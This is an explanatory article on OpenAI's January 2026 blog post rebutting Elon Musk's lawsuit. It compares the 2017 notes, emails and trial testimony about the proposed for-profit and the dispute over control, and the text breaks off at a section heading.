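# OpenAI's January 2026 blog post "The Truth Elon Left Out"

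## What is the post, and what is it answering?

OpenAI published the blog post *The truth Elon left out* on January 16, 2026, a little over three months before it was due to face Elon Musk at trial. Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, gave it tens of millions of dollars and left in 2018. He later sued, alleging that its leaders had taken his money for a charity and then turned the charity into a business. The post is a reply to one of Musk's court filings. In it, OpenAI says that Musk wanted a for-profit company too, left because he could not control it, and had now quoted private notes from 2017 misleadingly.

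OpenAI states nearly all of this in the opening paragraphs, before it comments on any documents. In the company's own order, the claims run as follows:

1. Musk cherry-picked snippets from Greg Brockman's private journal, and the surrounding text tells a very different story.
2. Musk and OpenAI agreed in 2017 that a for-profit structure would be the next phase.
3. The negotiations ended when OpenAI refused to give Musk full control.
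4. OpenAI rejected Musk's offer to merge it into Tesla, his car company.
5. OpenAI then tried to find another path together with Musk.
6. Musk quit, encouraging OpenAI to find its own way to raise billions of dollars and giving it a 0% chance of success without them.
7. OpenAI did find a way. A nonprofit now controls a for-profit company and owns a stake in it worth about $130 billion.
8. The lawsuit is Musk's fourth attempt at the same claims, and part of a campaign of harassment meant to slow OpenAI down and help xAI, Musk's own AI company.

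The documents OpenAI prints mainly concern the selective quotation and the 2017 agreement. For most of the other claims, the post gives the company's own account with a few short quotations.

### The people, the money and the lawsuit

OpenAI's founders announced the organization in December 2015 as a nonprofit, so it had no shareholders and relied on donations. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. Musk, who also runs the rocket company SpaceX, was a co-founder and co-chair. Two other co-founders now lead OpenAI: Sam Altman is chief executive, and Greg Brockman, who appears in the 2017 notes under his initials "gdb", is president. Ilya Sutskever was the co-founder with the strongest scientific reputation. Shivon Zilis was the go-between for Musk and the others in 2017.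 She joined OpenAI's board after Musk left and stepped down as he prepared to launch xAI. She also has children with Musk, which is relevant when her messages are cited as evidence.

Musk gave $38 million in seed money through an intermediary, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). OpenAI has said publicly that Musk gave less than $45 million, while other donors gave more than $90 million.

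The 2017 documents repeatedly use the terms "C-corp" and "B-corp". A C-corp is an ordinary US for-profit company. The founders used "B-corp" to mean a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose. A person could therefore want OpenAI to become a B-corp, with investors and shares, and still think of it as serving a charitable mission. OpenAI's for-profit arm has been a PBC since a restructuring in October 2025. The original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls it.

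Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, dropped that case, and sued again in federal court that August. The claims that mattered most by January 2026 were fraud and breach of charitable trust, which means misusing property that a donor gave for a specific charitable purpose and that the recipient has a legal duty to use for it. (A jury found for OpenAI in May 2026, on the ground that Musk had sued too late.)

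### How the post works

The body of the post consists of three comparisons. Each begins with a passage from Musk's brief, the court filing that OpenAI is answering. A longer extract from the 2017 notes follows, under a heading containing the word "actual", and then OpenAI's commentary. Blue marks the words that Musk's lawyers quoted, and red marks emphasis that OpenAI added. In the last and longest extract, purple marks the places where Brockman was writing down what Musk had said.

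The first comparison is about a phone call in September 2017. Musk's lawyers wrote that Musk had insisted OpenAI remain an essentially philanthropic endeavor. OpenAI prints notes of the call, in which Musk uses that phrase while asking how to move from a nonprofit to a B-corp or C-corp. The other two comparisons use notes from November 6, 2017. Musk's lawyers had quoted Brockman's conclusion that they wanted the B-corp to show that Musk's co-founders "secretly had other plans". OpenAI adds the preceding discussion with Altman and Sutskever. The last comparison covers the lines that did OpenAI the most damage, in which Brockman worried about telling Musk that they were committed to the nonprofit. This extract is many paragraphs long and includes Brockman's record of Musk predicting that donors would never put up the money.

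Musk's lawyers call this material a diary, and OpenAI calls it journal entries. Neither name fits all of it, because parts read like minutes, with a speaker's name before each remark. In other parts, Brockman thinks through what to do and how he felt about it. "Brockman's notes" is the more neutral name. Musk's side obtained them through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each party must hand over relevant documents, so Brockman presumably did not write them for others to read.

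OpenAI's extracts are much longer than the quotations in Musk's brief, but they are also selective. OpenAI marks a gap in the extract about commitment with an ellipsis, and its commentary quotes lines from the November 6 entry that appear in none of the extracts, including a ranked list of options for the way forward. Readers can therefore check the brief's quotations against much more text, but the post doesn't include the whole entry, which they would need to check OpenAI's selections.

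After the comparisons, OpenAI tells the rest of the story, without long extracts, in a section headed "What happened next". It covers the fundraising of early 2018, a plan to raise $10 billion by selling a new digital currency (an "initial coin offering", which both sides soon lost enthusiasm for), Musk's resignation that February, and the years up to the lawsuit.

### Which filing OpenAI was answering

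OpenAI refers to Musk's brief only as his "latest court filing" and links to it. The filing is almost certainly Musk's opposition to OpenAI's motion for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial that a judge may give only when no important fact is in real dispute. OpenAI (2025) filed its motion on October 17, 2025. It argued that one of Musk's claims, unjust enrichment, should fail because the alleged misrepresentations could not support a fraud theory, Musk had not justifiably relied on them, and he had in any case missed the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for suing. Musk's lawyers filed papers opposing the motion, according to MLex's *Musk argues Microsoft, OpenAI can't avoid US suit over recapitalization*.

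The exhibit numbers link the brief that OpenAI excerpts to the motion that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled on. In the excerpts, Musk's lawyers cite Brockman's worries about commitment as exhibit 43, at pages 2 and 3. The judge also cites these lines as exhibit 43, on page 18 of her order. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Are diary entries of Greg Brockman for OpenAI Elon Musk's best evidence* (2026) reprints that passage of the order. She took the number from a declaration, a sworn statement to which lawyers attach their evidence. Lawyers normally number exhibits afresh for each major filing, so the matching number would be an odd coincidence if the brief belonged to another dispute in the case. A docket number would be stronger evidence, but it would be surprising if the identification were wrong.

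To defeat the motion, Musk only had to show that a reasonable jury could side with him. Lawyers with that job look for the most helpful sentences in the record and put them first. Their briefs are likely to contain many clipped quotations, so clipping alone is weak evidence of bad faith, though that would not excuse any quotation that reverses the meaning of its source.

The word "latest" in the post could also mislead. The judge heard argument on the motion on January 7, so Musk's lawyers must have written the opposition before then. The more recent change was that the public could read more of the record by the middle of January.

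### January 2026

At the January 7 hearing in Oakland, Gonzalez Rogers said a jury would have to decide whether Altman had promised Musk that OpenAI would not convert to a for-profit. She did not formally rule that day, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won't Shake Musk's Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026). The trial was then due to begin on March 30. In *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), the journalist Alex Heath quotes her as saying in court that part of the case was "whether a jury believes the people who will testify". Heath also reports that thousands of pages of evidence became public around this time, including parts of the sworn depositions that Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and others gave in 2025.

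Gonzalez Rogers issued the written order on Thursday, January 15. Swift (2026) reported that evening, in *OpenAI bid to block trial on Musk's fraud claims denied*, that the judge had mostly denied the motions by OpenAI and its co-defendant Microsoft and had narrowed the claims against Microsoft. The case would go to a jury in late April. Gonzalez Rogers quoted Brockman's notes when she let the fraud claim proceed.

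OpenAI published its post the next day, January 16. By then, pages from the court file showing the most quotable lines of the notes were circulating on X, the social network Musk owns. OpenAI argues only with Musk and his brief in the post, and never mentions the order. That omission is odd, because OpenAI had more to answer than Musk's choice of quotations. A federal judge had just read some of the same lines and found that a jury could reasonably infer from them that Brockman had deceived someone, though she did not find that he had.

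The notes themselves remained under seal, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI lawsuits. Most people who formed a view of them that week therefore relied on passages that Musk's lawyers, the judge or OpenAI had chosen.

### First reactions

Altman promoted the post on X the same day. He wrote that Musk was "cherry-picking things to make greg look bad", and that Musk had in fact been pushing for a new structure while Brockman and Sutskever spent a lot of time working out whether they could meet his demands. In a second message, Altman said he had forgotten that Musk wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars, and felt he needed and deserved majority equity. Gairola (2026) reproduces both messages in *OpenAI Accuses Elon Musk Of 'Cherry-Picking' Evidence In Lawsuit*.

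The lawyers' statements from those days are about the order, not the post. Marc Toberoff, who represents Musk, told Bloomberg that the ruling confirmed there was substantial evidence of "knowingly false assurances" by OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI called the lawsuit baseless and part of a pattern of harassment, much as it did in the post. Musk had already told Altman "You stole a non-profit" in an exchange on X.

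Press coverage was quick and not always careful. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI cofounder's journal seemingly outlines plot with Altman to oust Musk* fairly pointed out that OpenAI had confirmed the notes were real by answering the excerpts, and had passed over some of the worst ones. For example, the post omits Brockman's line calling the moment "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and the question that follows, about what would take him to $1 billion. But the article also listed as unanswered a remark about a "very nasty fight" with Musk, which OpenAI prints in full and discusses. And it quoted Brockman as writing "it's super clear how we get there", while OpenAI's extract has the opposite, "not super clear".

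Other outlets made small errors that blurred the line between the notes and OpenAI's commentary on them, making one party's recollection sound like a document. Gairola attributed the Mars passage to internal notes, although it appears only in OpenAI's commentary. Windows Central's *OpenAI rejected a Tesla merger years ago* wrote that Musk had "revealed" his wish for full control, but the source was OpenAI's description of what Musk had said in private.

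Opinion on the case leaned towards Musk at this point. Gairola reports that bettors on Kalshi, a prediction market, gave him about a 64% chance of winning. On January 20, Swift (2026) wrote in *Diary of OpenAI co-founder threatens trouble in looming US trial against Musk* that the notes and Brockman's sworn testimony about them looked like a major problem for the defendants. ChatGPT Is Eating the World was more reserved, saying that one reading of the notes would support Musk's claim of fraud but other readings might be innocuous.

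### What OpenAI had published before

OpenAI had already presented much of this argument in public twice. On March 5, 2024, days after Musk's original lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) published *OpenAI and Elon Musk* under the names of Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and two other co-founders, whereas the January 2026 post carries only the company's name. The 2024 post said that everyone had realized in 2017 that AGI would cost billions of dollars a year. It also said that Musk had wanted majority equity, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive, and had proposed a merger with Tesla when he did not get them. It supported this account with a handful of emails.

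OpenAI (2024) published its next, far more detailed rebuttal, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, on December 13 of that year. It included a timeline from 2015 onwards, long email chains, text messages between Brockman and Zilis, and the registration of Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, a public benefit corporation that Musk had ordered in September 2017.

Most of the story OpenAI told in January 2026 was old. The December 2024 post had already mentioned the $80 billion for Mars, which Altman said he had forgotten, and complained that Musk was on his "fourth attempt".

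The new material was the extracts from Brockman's private notes. Much of what OpenAI chose to release in 2024 was correspondence that Musk had written or received, which is good evidence of what he knew. The notes are better evidence of what Brockman intended, but they don't show what Musk knew unless someone passed their contents on to him. Musk's lawyers had brought the notes into the case, and in 2026 OpenAI was explaining documents it might well have preferred to keep private.

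In March 2024, OpenAI spent a paragraph on whether its mission required it to make its technology open source, meaning to publish it for anyone to use. It cited an email in which Sutskever told Musk that it would make sense to become less open as AI advanced, and Musk's reply, "Yup". The January 2026 post leaves this argument out. It responds to Musk's claim that OpenAI had to stay a nonprofit, but not to his claim about open source, which was still part of the case. According to Bloomberg, the judge described Musk as claiming that he had attached two conditions to his gifts, that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and that it be open source.

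The series continued after January. During the trial, OpenAI maintained a web page against Musk, *The truth about Elon Musk and OpenAI*, which PC Gamer covered at the time in *'Motivated by jealousy': OpenAI lashes out at Elon in blog post*. OpenAI has since added the jury's verdict to the page. Its tone is harsher than the January post's, and it attributes Musk's lawsuits to jealousy, regret at having walked away, and a wish to derail a competitor.

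## Did Musk agree in 2017 that OpenAI needed a for-profit?

Yes, he agreed for at least a few weeks. By September 2017, Musk was telling his co-founders that OpenAI should change from a nonprofit to some kind of company with a philanthropic aim, and he had his wealth manager register one. OpenAI's post is right about this, and Musk's lawyers quoted the conversation misleadingly. It's harder to say what kind of for-profit Musk had agreed to. The kind he described to the jury in 2026 doesn't look much like the one he was planning in 2017.

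### Why money became a problem

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it announced that donors had committed $1 billion. According to the counterclaims OpenAI (2025) filed against Musk, he had insisted on that figure when his co-founders suggested $100 million, and had promised to cover whatever others didn't give. Most of the money never arrived. In its motion for summary judgment, OpenAI (2025) put its charitable contributions from 2016 to 2020 at about $133.2 million. Musk was giving $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, according to the judge's account of the facts in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*.

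The founders came to see donations as too small largely because of what OpenAI learned in 2017 from training a program to play Dota 2, a video game for teams of five. OpenAI had started with a simpler version for one player against another. Sutskever described the work in an update to Musk on June 12, which OpenAI published in December 2024. Each Dota experiment used more than a thousand processor cores, and adding computing power kept improving the results. Researchers had also recently worked out how to spread one experiment across hundreds of chips. Before that, a large cluster had only let a lab run more experiments side by side, so a university group could keep up with Google. Sutskever now thought a competitive lab needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before. He wanted ten times as many GPUs, the chips that labs use to train AI, within two months. Musk replied the next morning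 that they should find the least expensive way to make sure computing power was "not a constraint".

A month later, on July 12, Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman an email titled "The business of building AGI". He proposed going from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. He also wanted to grow the staff from 55 to 200 by January 2020. Hardware spending would have to rise exponentially every year, though he thought OpenAI could build AGI with less than $10 billion in hardware. He wrote that these plans would "ultimately require large amounts of capital" and called funding the biggest piece outside their direct control.

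OpenAI has since made these numbers sound more dramatic. In its counterclaims, it said the Dota work had revealed costs that "would run in the billions of dollars annually". Sutskever's $10 billion was a ceiling on hardware spending for the whole project, not per year. The computers he wanted for the next twelve months would have cost about $18 million, slightly less than Musk alone was giving each year, though Musk's money also had to pay for other things. The founders were worried about how much costs would grow. By November, Brockman's notes give an upper bound of $150 million for 2018, more than donors ended up giving over five years.

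At least one possible donor might have paid to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* describes a September 2017 email in which Zilis passed on news from Altman to Musk that Holden Karnofsky, a leading figure in the effective altruism movement, was "irked by the move to for-profit" and had potentially offered more money if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. But nobody seems to have had a donor willing to give billions, and Brockman wrote to Musk in January 2018 that he had found some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite" for investments. At the trial, Altman testified that a for-profit structure had been the only way to raise the amount OpenAI needed, as reported in Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The 2017 documents can't prove that, because nobody tested the alternative for long.

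Musk's lawyers accept much of this history. In the passage OpenAI reprints, they wrote that the founders became concerned in 2017 that building AGI would take more money than a nonprofit could raise, and discussed creating a for-profit arm. They disagree with OpenAI about what Musk wanted.

### What Musk wrote before September

OpenAI's account starts in November 2015, before the organization existed. Altman had proposed a nonprofit lab linked to Y Combinator, the startup accelerator where he worked. On November 20, Musk replied that the structure didn't seem optimal and that it was "Probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". This is good evidence that he did not object in principle to putting a company beside a charity. But he suggested it because of how employees would be paid, not because of the cost of computers. Under Altman's plan, they would have drawn a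 salary from the nonprofit and also held Y Combinator stock, which Musk thought muddied their incentives.

In another email to Altman, which Field dates only to November 2015, Musk suggested something quite different, an "independent, pure play 501c3" (a tax-exempt US charity) whose surplus revenue would go into its cash reserves. The founders did set up a charity. According to Quartz (2026), Musk testified about that decision at the trial, "I could have started it as a for profit and I chose not to."

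In December 2016, a year after OpenAI launched, Musk told associates at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that setting up OpenAI as a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move". He was worried that DeepMind, Google's AI lab, was moving faster and that OpenAI lacked urgency. He didn't send this to his OpenAI co-founders, so it can't be part of any agreement with them, but it makes it hard to argue that they talked him into the idea of a for-profit in the summer of 2017.

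On July 13, 2017, the day after Sutskever's email about costs, Brockman and Sutskever met Musk to discuss, among other things, merging with Cerebras, a startup that designed AI chips. Brockman texted Zilis that evening that the conversation had "turned into talking about structure". By his account, Musk said that a nonprofit was definitely right early on but "may not be the right one now", and he and Sutskever agreed. OpenAI quotes that last phrase in its counterclaims as if Musk had written it, but the words are Brockman's paraphrase. The paraphrase is probably faithful, because Brockman wrote it within hours to someone who worked for Musk and could easily check. However, he also reported that Musk was about to go to Sun Valley to ask someone for a donation, so Musk was still raising money for the nonprofit in the same week that he questioned it.

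On July 21, Musk forwarded a New York Times article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He wrote that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain what OpenAI developed, and added, "Maybe another reason to change course." Brockman replied that he agreed completely. He proposed that OpenAI be a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit doing research and hardware from 2018, and a government project at some unknown date. Musk neither accepted nor rejected this, but said he had a "tentative game plan" and wanted to talk at the weekend.

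OpenAI's lawyer showed jurors this exchange. The email is about China, though Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) describes Musk as wanting to change course to keep up with business demands. The word "another" in the email suggests he already had other reasons, and the July 13 meeting makes it fairly clear what course he had in mind. Still, the explicit plan for a for-profit in 2018 was Brockman's.

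On August 11, OpenAI's program beat one of the world's best Dota players in a one-on-one match. Musk emailed his co-founders that night to ask for a meeting the next afternoon. "Time to make the next step for OpenAI", he wrote. "This is the triggering event."

He didn't say what the step was. The best evidence is that the founders then spent about six weeks negotiating over shares and board seats, and a nonprofit has no shares to divide. By the end of August, nobody in Zilis's exchange with Musk was still asking whether to create a for-profit. Zilis was reporting on how Brockman wanted to split the equity, and on the co-founders' unease about how much control Musk would have.

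### The September call and the word "remain"

The call notes in the post's first comparison come from the middle of these negotiations. Brockman first asks how much of Musk's time to plan for, and Musk answers that OpenAI will be his top priority in the coming weeks. Musk says they need a way to turn the nonprofit into something else that is still an "essentially philanthropic endeavor". He adds that it would be a "B-corp or C-corp or something", that they must tell the story without losing the "moral high ground", and that this is "absolutely vital".

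In the brief, Musk's lawyers claimed he had made two demands: "any new entity" had to support the nonprofit's mission, and OpenAI had to "remain" "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". Only the words about philanthropy come from the call, and the lawyers added "remain".

The verb "remain" changes the meaning a great deal. It implies that Musk wanted to keep OpenAI as it was while others tried to change it. In the notes, he asks how to turn OpenAI from a nonprofit into a for-profit company and names two possible kinds. "Essentially philanthropic" describes what he wanted the new company to be like, but in the brief the same words sound like an objection to creating one.

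There is something to be said for the lawyers. OpenAI was philanthropic before the proposed change and Musk wanted it to be philanthropic afterwards, so in a loose sense he did want it to remain so. They had also just told the court that the founders discussed a for-profit arm, and the phrase "any new entity" assumes that there might be one. A careful judge would not have concluded from the brief that Musk had ruled out a for-profit. (Gonzalez Rogers did use "remain" with the same quotation in her own summary of the facts.)

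But the choice of verb is hard to excuse in this context. Musk was suing because, he said, his co-founders had promised him that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. A reader who knows that will naturally take "remain essentially philanthropic" to mean "remain a nonprofit". In the notes, though, Musk distinguished between the two, saying he wanted to leave the nonprofit form but keep the philanthropic character.

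OpenAI's reply covers only part of what the lawyers wrote. The phrase about supporting the nonprofit's mission doesn't appear in the call notes, so the lawyers must have taken it from another document or from testimony. Because OpenAI doesn't reproduce the source, readers of the post can't tell whether the lawyers quoted it fairly.

### OpenAI's own reading of the call

In its commentary, OpenAI says that Sutskever, "not Elon", suggested that the for-profit should have a connection to the mission. This account is about as selective as the passage it corrects. In the notes, Musk's remark about a philanthropic endeavor comes before Sutskever has spoken, and OpenAI highlights that remark in blue.

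Sutskever considered keeping the nonprofit and creating an ordinary C-corp next to it, but found this less appealing because a C-corp would not be "beholden". He preferred a new entity that was beholden to the mission, which he described as minimizing existential risk by building friendly AGI. Musk agreed that this sounded better, and mentioned that he had never heard of a B-corp until Altman brought it up. So Musk wanted the company to be philanthropic, Altman had told him about a legal form that might suit, and Sutskever explained why it would be better than a C-corp. OpenAI could fairly have credited Sutskever with wanting a firmer commitment than Musk had asked for, but it claimed more than that.

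The notes are too rough to show how sincere Musk was about the philanthropy. "Must tell the story" sounds like public relations, and someone who mainly feared bad press might well talk about the moral high ground, but so might someone who cared about the charity. OpenAI's commentary doesn't mention the remark.

OpenAI has stronger evidence for its main conclusion, that Musk did not think OpenAI had to stay solely a nonprofit. After agreeing with Sutskever, Musk said a B-corp did "sound like right move". He also said they would not shut down the nonprofit, which should "still exist in some form". OpenAI also argues that he had accepted the structure it has today, which is a much bigger claim and depends on facts from after 2017.

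The post could have made more of two other lines in the call. Sutskever said that he had no opinion about the nonprofit's future "as long as the main entity has something fundamentally philanthropic". He almost certainly meant the new company, since a charity would already be philanthropic. Musk didn't object to calling it the main entity and asked what its name should be. Sutskever suggested OpenAI, for continuity, and Musk agreed. Under this plan, the for-profit would have taken the name and become the center of the organization. The nonprofit would have survived, but nobody on the call tried to define its form.

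### The company Musk registered

Musk ended the call by promising to work out the B-corp details the next day and start the process as quickly as possible. In a text message that September, later a trial exhibit, he told Zilis and others that it was time to set up a B-corp for OpenAI, "as I promised Greg and Ilya". Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's wealth, then registered a Delaware public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. on September 15. OpenAI points out that the name resembles SpaceX's full name, Space Exploration Technologies.

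The strongest evidence in the record of what Musk wanted is that he described the company as something he had promised to create, and his own employee created it. Emails about changing course can mean several things, and notes of a call depend on who took them. By then Musk was plainly doing more than considering an idea of Brockman's.

The registration proves less about the terms. Registering a company in Delaware is quick and cheap, and it doesn't settle who will own the shares or what will happen to an existing charity. The founders were still arguing about ownership and control. On September 20, five days after the registration, Musk broke off the talks and told the others to do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit.

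### The for-profit Musk says he would have accepted

At trial, Musk did not deny that he had been open to a for-profit. His lawyer, Steven Molo, told jurors in his opening statement that the founders had discussed a for-profit entity to support the nonprofit, according to Michigan Public (2026). Musk gave his fullest answer later that day, testifying that the founders had "brainstormed" ways to fund the charity, including money from Tesla. He said he had been open to "a small for-profit" whose money would go to the nonprofit, provided that "the tail didn't wag the dog" (The Verge, *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s court battle*).

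Musk added conditions over the next two days. He testified that a for-profit could help the nonprofit but "can't become the main thing" or far exceed it, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders* (2026). He said he had nothing against for-profit AI companies but objected to turning a nonprofit into one, which he compared to having your cake and eating it too.

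Musk was also willing to accept outside investors if their profits were capped. *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, pressed him on earlier testimony that capping investors' profits would keep a for-profit within the nonprofit agreement. Musk replied, "It depends on how high." He testified that the investments OpenAI took in 2019 and 2021 were not a problem, because the investors' returns were capped (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

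In his earlier, less specific deposition, Musk said he had agreed to keep funding OpenAI once he understood "what the forward structure was" and knew that "the fundamental mission of being a nonprofit open-source company continued". This suggests that he saw nonprofit status as part of the mission, whereas on the September call he had treated the legal form as something they could change while keeping the mission.

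Savitt also asked Musk whether, in 2017, he had been open to OpenAI being a for-profit and had discussed it. The two men talked over each other several times before Savitt withdrew the question, according to The Verge's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. Musk had effectively answered it two days earlier.

Musk called the company "small" in his answer, but nothing in the call notes suggests a small company that would exist to fund a charity. Zilis had told him in August that Brockman and Sutskever hoped to raise well over $100 million to begin with. In a September 13 email, Musk imagined a board of 12 people, or 16 "if this board really ends up deciding the fate of the world". He would have held a majority of the shares at first, although he testified that his stake would have shrunk quickly as investors joined. Nobody on the call mentioned sending profits to the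 nonprofit or capping what investors could make.

These limits might have appeared once lawyers drafted the terms. The founders never got that far, and "essentially philanthropic" could cover quite strict rules about profit. Musk may also remember conversations that nobody wrote down. But "a small for-profit" is not a credible description of the plan that he and his co-founders were pursuing in September 2017, and "brainstormed" is too weak for a company that he had promised to create and then had registered.

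### What he agreed to, and what is still open

OpenAI claims in the post that it and Musk agreed in 2017 that a for-profit structure would be the next phase. That is accurate for August and the first weeks of September. They agreed on the general direction, a B-corp as the likely form, and a philanthropic purpose, but had not agreed on how to divide ownership and control.

It's less clear that Musk thought OpenAI needed a for-profit because donations couldn't cover the cost, as OpenAI usually says. Sutskever made that argument to him in July, but in his surviving messages up to September, Musk instead complains about a lack of urgency and worries about China. He certainly knew that computing power was expensive, and may have thought the funding problem too obvious to repeat.

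The documents also don't show that Musk would have supported a for-profit run by someone else. During the weeks when he was enthusiastic, he expected to control the new company at the start. His agreement may have depended on that, and if so, it is weak evidence of how he would have felt about Altman leading one.

He also seems to have changed his mind more than once that winter about whether a for-profit would work. According to OpenAI's commentary, Musk said a few weeks after the talks collapsed that it was a happy accident the for-profit hadn't materialized, because it could never have raised enough. By mid-January 2018, OpenAI says, he was supporting the plan to sell a digital currency, which would have involved a for-profit subsidiary. At the end of that month he rejected the currency plan in an email, and wrote that a major expansion of OpenAI would require "a major increase in funds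 donated". Only the last of these positions is in his own words, so this reading depends on OpenAI's account of the others being right.

Even if everything OpenAI says about the summer of 2017 is true, Musk's co-founders could still have misled him that autumn. His fraud claim was about assurances he said he received after the September talks failed. He testified that he had known about the early discussions of a for-profit but that Altman had reassured him, according to Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk spars with OpenAI attorney, grilled on AI profits*.

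## Did Musk leave because he could not get control?

Control was the main reason the for-profit talks failed in September 2017, but it doesn't explain Musk's resignation nearly as well. He stayed another five months, and in his last published messages before leaving he complained mostly about money, Google's lead and how OpenAI was run.

OpenAI has sometimes told Musk's failure to get control and his departure as a single story. In December 2024, it wrote that when Musk "didn't get majority equity and full control, he walked away". Its lawyer, Savitt, told jurors that they were there because Musk "didn't get his way with OpenAI", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In the January 2026 post, OpenAI was more careful, saying that the talks ended over control and that Musk quit months later after deciding OpenAI couldn't raise enough money.

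### What Musk asked for

On September 4, 2017, Zilis texted Brockman that Musk "sounded fairly non-negotiable on his equity being between 50-60", meaning 50% to 60% of the new company's shares. This was only her impression, but she was the go-between, and Musk has since confirmed that he wanted a majority. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that he was OpenAI's largest backer and thought his stake should reflect that. Altman conceded on the stand that Musk was "proposing to put in a lot of money".

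Zilis and Brockman were discussing a proposal that left all the power with the board, so a majority of the shares would not have determined who ran the company. Musk would always have three board seats or a quarter of the total, whichever was larger. Either Zilis or Brockman asked what power a given percentage of the shares would carry.

Musk emailed his own proposal for the board to Sutskever and Brockman on September 13. Ordinary shareholders would elect Brockman, Sutskever and Altman to three seats. The first round of investors, in which Musk would have a supermajority, would appoint "four (not three)", giving him four of the seven votes at the start. He thought the board would likely grow to 16 people, where his four seats would carry 25% of the votes, which he called his "min comfort level".

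In its 2024 timeline, OpenAI quotes Musk's statement that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" and omits the end of the sentence, "but this will change quickly". OpenAI did not hide those words, since the whole email appears directly below, but it cut the quotation short in much the same way as Musk's lawyers did with theirs.

But nothing in Musk's email obliged him to give up control, quickly or at all. Under the rules he proposed, nobody could join or leave the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two directors could block a new member. If Musk's four appointees voted as he wished, he could have kept the board at seven members, and kept his majority, for as long as he liked. He probably didn't design the rule for that purpose. He wrote that he was "super tired", and that if everyone else they had asked to join the board was against them,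 "we should probably lose".

At the trial, Musk said that new shareholders would have diluted his control, as happened at Tesla, where he began with a majority and now owns about 15% (Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*). OpenAI replies that he never gave any assurance that this would happen. Altman testified that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but was unwilling to put that in a contract. If Altman remembers this correctly, it counts heavily against Musk, because he would have had little to lose from a written limit if he meant to give up control anyway.

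OpenAI has not published a message in which Musk asks to be chief executive, but his co-founders reminded him in writing on September 20 that he had said he needed the post so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he also said he hated being a CEO. Musk didn't dispute this in his replies. Brockman testified that Musk had at first seemed open to Altman having the job, according to Dworetzky and Harris (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

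Altman wanted the title too. In the same email, Brockman and Sutskever told him they didn't understand why it was so important to him and that his stated reasons had changed. OpenAI doesn't mention this rivalry in the January 2026 post.

### Sutskever's email of September 20

Sutskever sent the email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts" and signed it for himself and Brockman. They had come very close to a deal. The day before, while considering their "final commitment", they had realized they had been careless about what control of the company could mean for the world.

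They argued that the proposed structure gave Musk "a path where you end up with unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them he didn't want that, but his insistence on being CEO suggested otherwise. They feared that as the company got closer to AGI, he would choose to keep his control, whatever he intended now. Musk had said that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They replied that once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter much more than any individual, so a threat to leave would no longer restrain him. Musk worried that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". They thought it made no sense to respond by building a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to.

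This email is the best evidence for OpenAI's claim that the talks failed over control. Sutskever sent it to Musk during the talks, years before anyone sued. Its argument is also good, especially given the board rules, because it doesn't depend on Musk having had bad intentions.

It is less clear that OpenAI "refused" him, as the post says. Brockman and Sutskever listed their concerns, said they hoped to resolve them, and asked all four founders to meet that day. Musk replied, "Discussions are over", nine minutes later if the time stamps in OpenAI's copy are right. They may not be, because Altman's reply has the same time stamp and the judge dates it to the next day. Musk withdrew his terms, saying he would stop funding OpenAI until the others made "a firm commitment to stay" but that this was "not an ultimatum to accept what was discussed before".

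Musk told jurors that his co-founders "had gone back on what they had agreed on previously" and really wanted as much ownership as possible, Bloomberg reported. Brockman and Sutskever's email partly supports his first complaint. In it, they admitted that they had kept their concerns quiet for fear of harming the relationship. They wrote that they had been ready to sweep the question of long-term control "under the rug", while Altman "stood his ground". But Zilis testified that the four founders never all agreed on any of the ideas they discussed, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*, so the deal Musk lost was probably close but not yet agreed.

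Musk's complaint about ownership is harder to judge. In the email, the two offered to give up their equity and make themselves "easily firable". They admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. That same month, Brockman wrote privately that accepting Musk's terms "nukes two things", their "ability to choose" and "the economics". The judge quotes this passage in the order on FindLaw. Altman testified that he was frustrated because the proposed split didn't reflect the work he and the others had done. Money was part of the quarrel, though their main objection in the email was about control.

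### Brockman's account of the meeting

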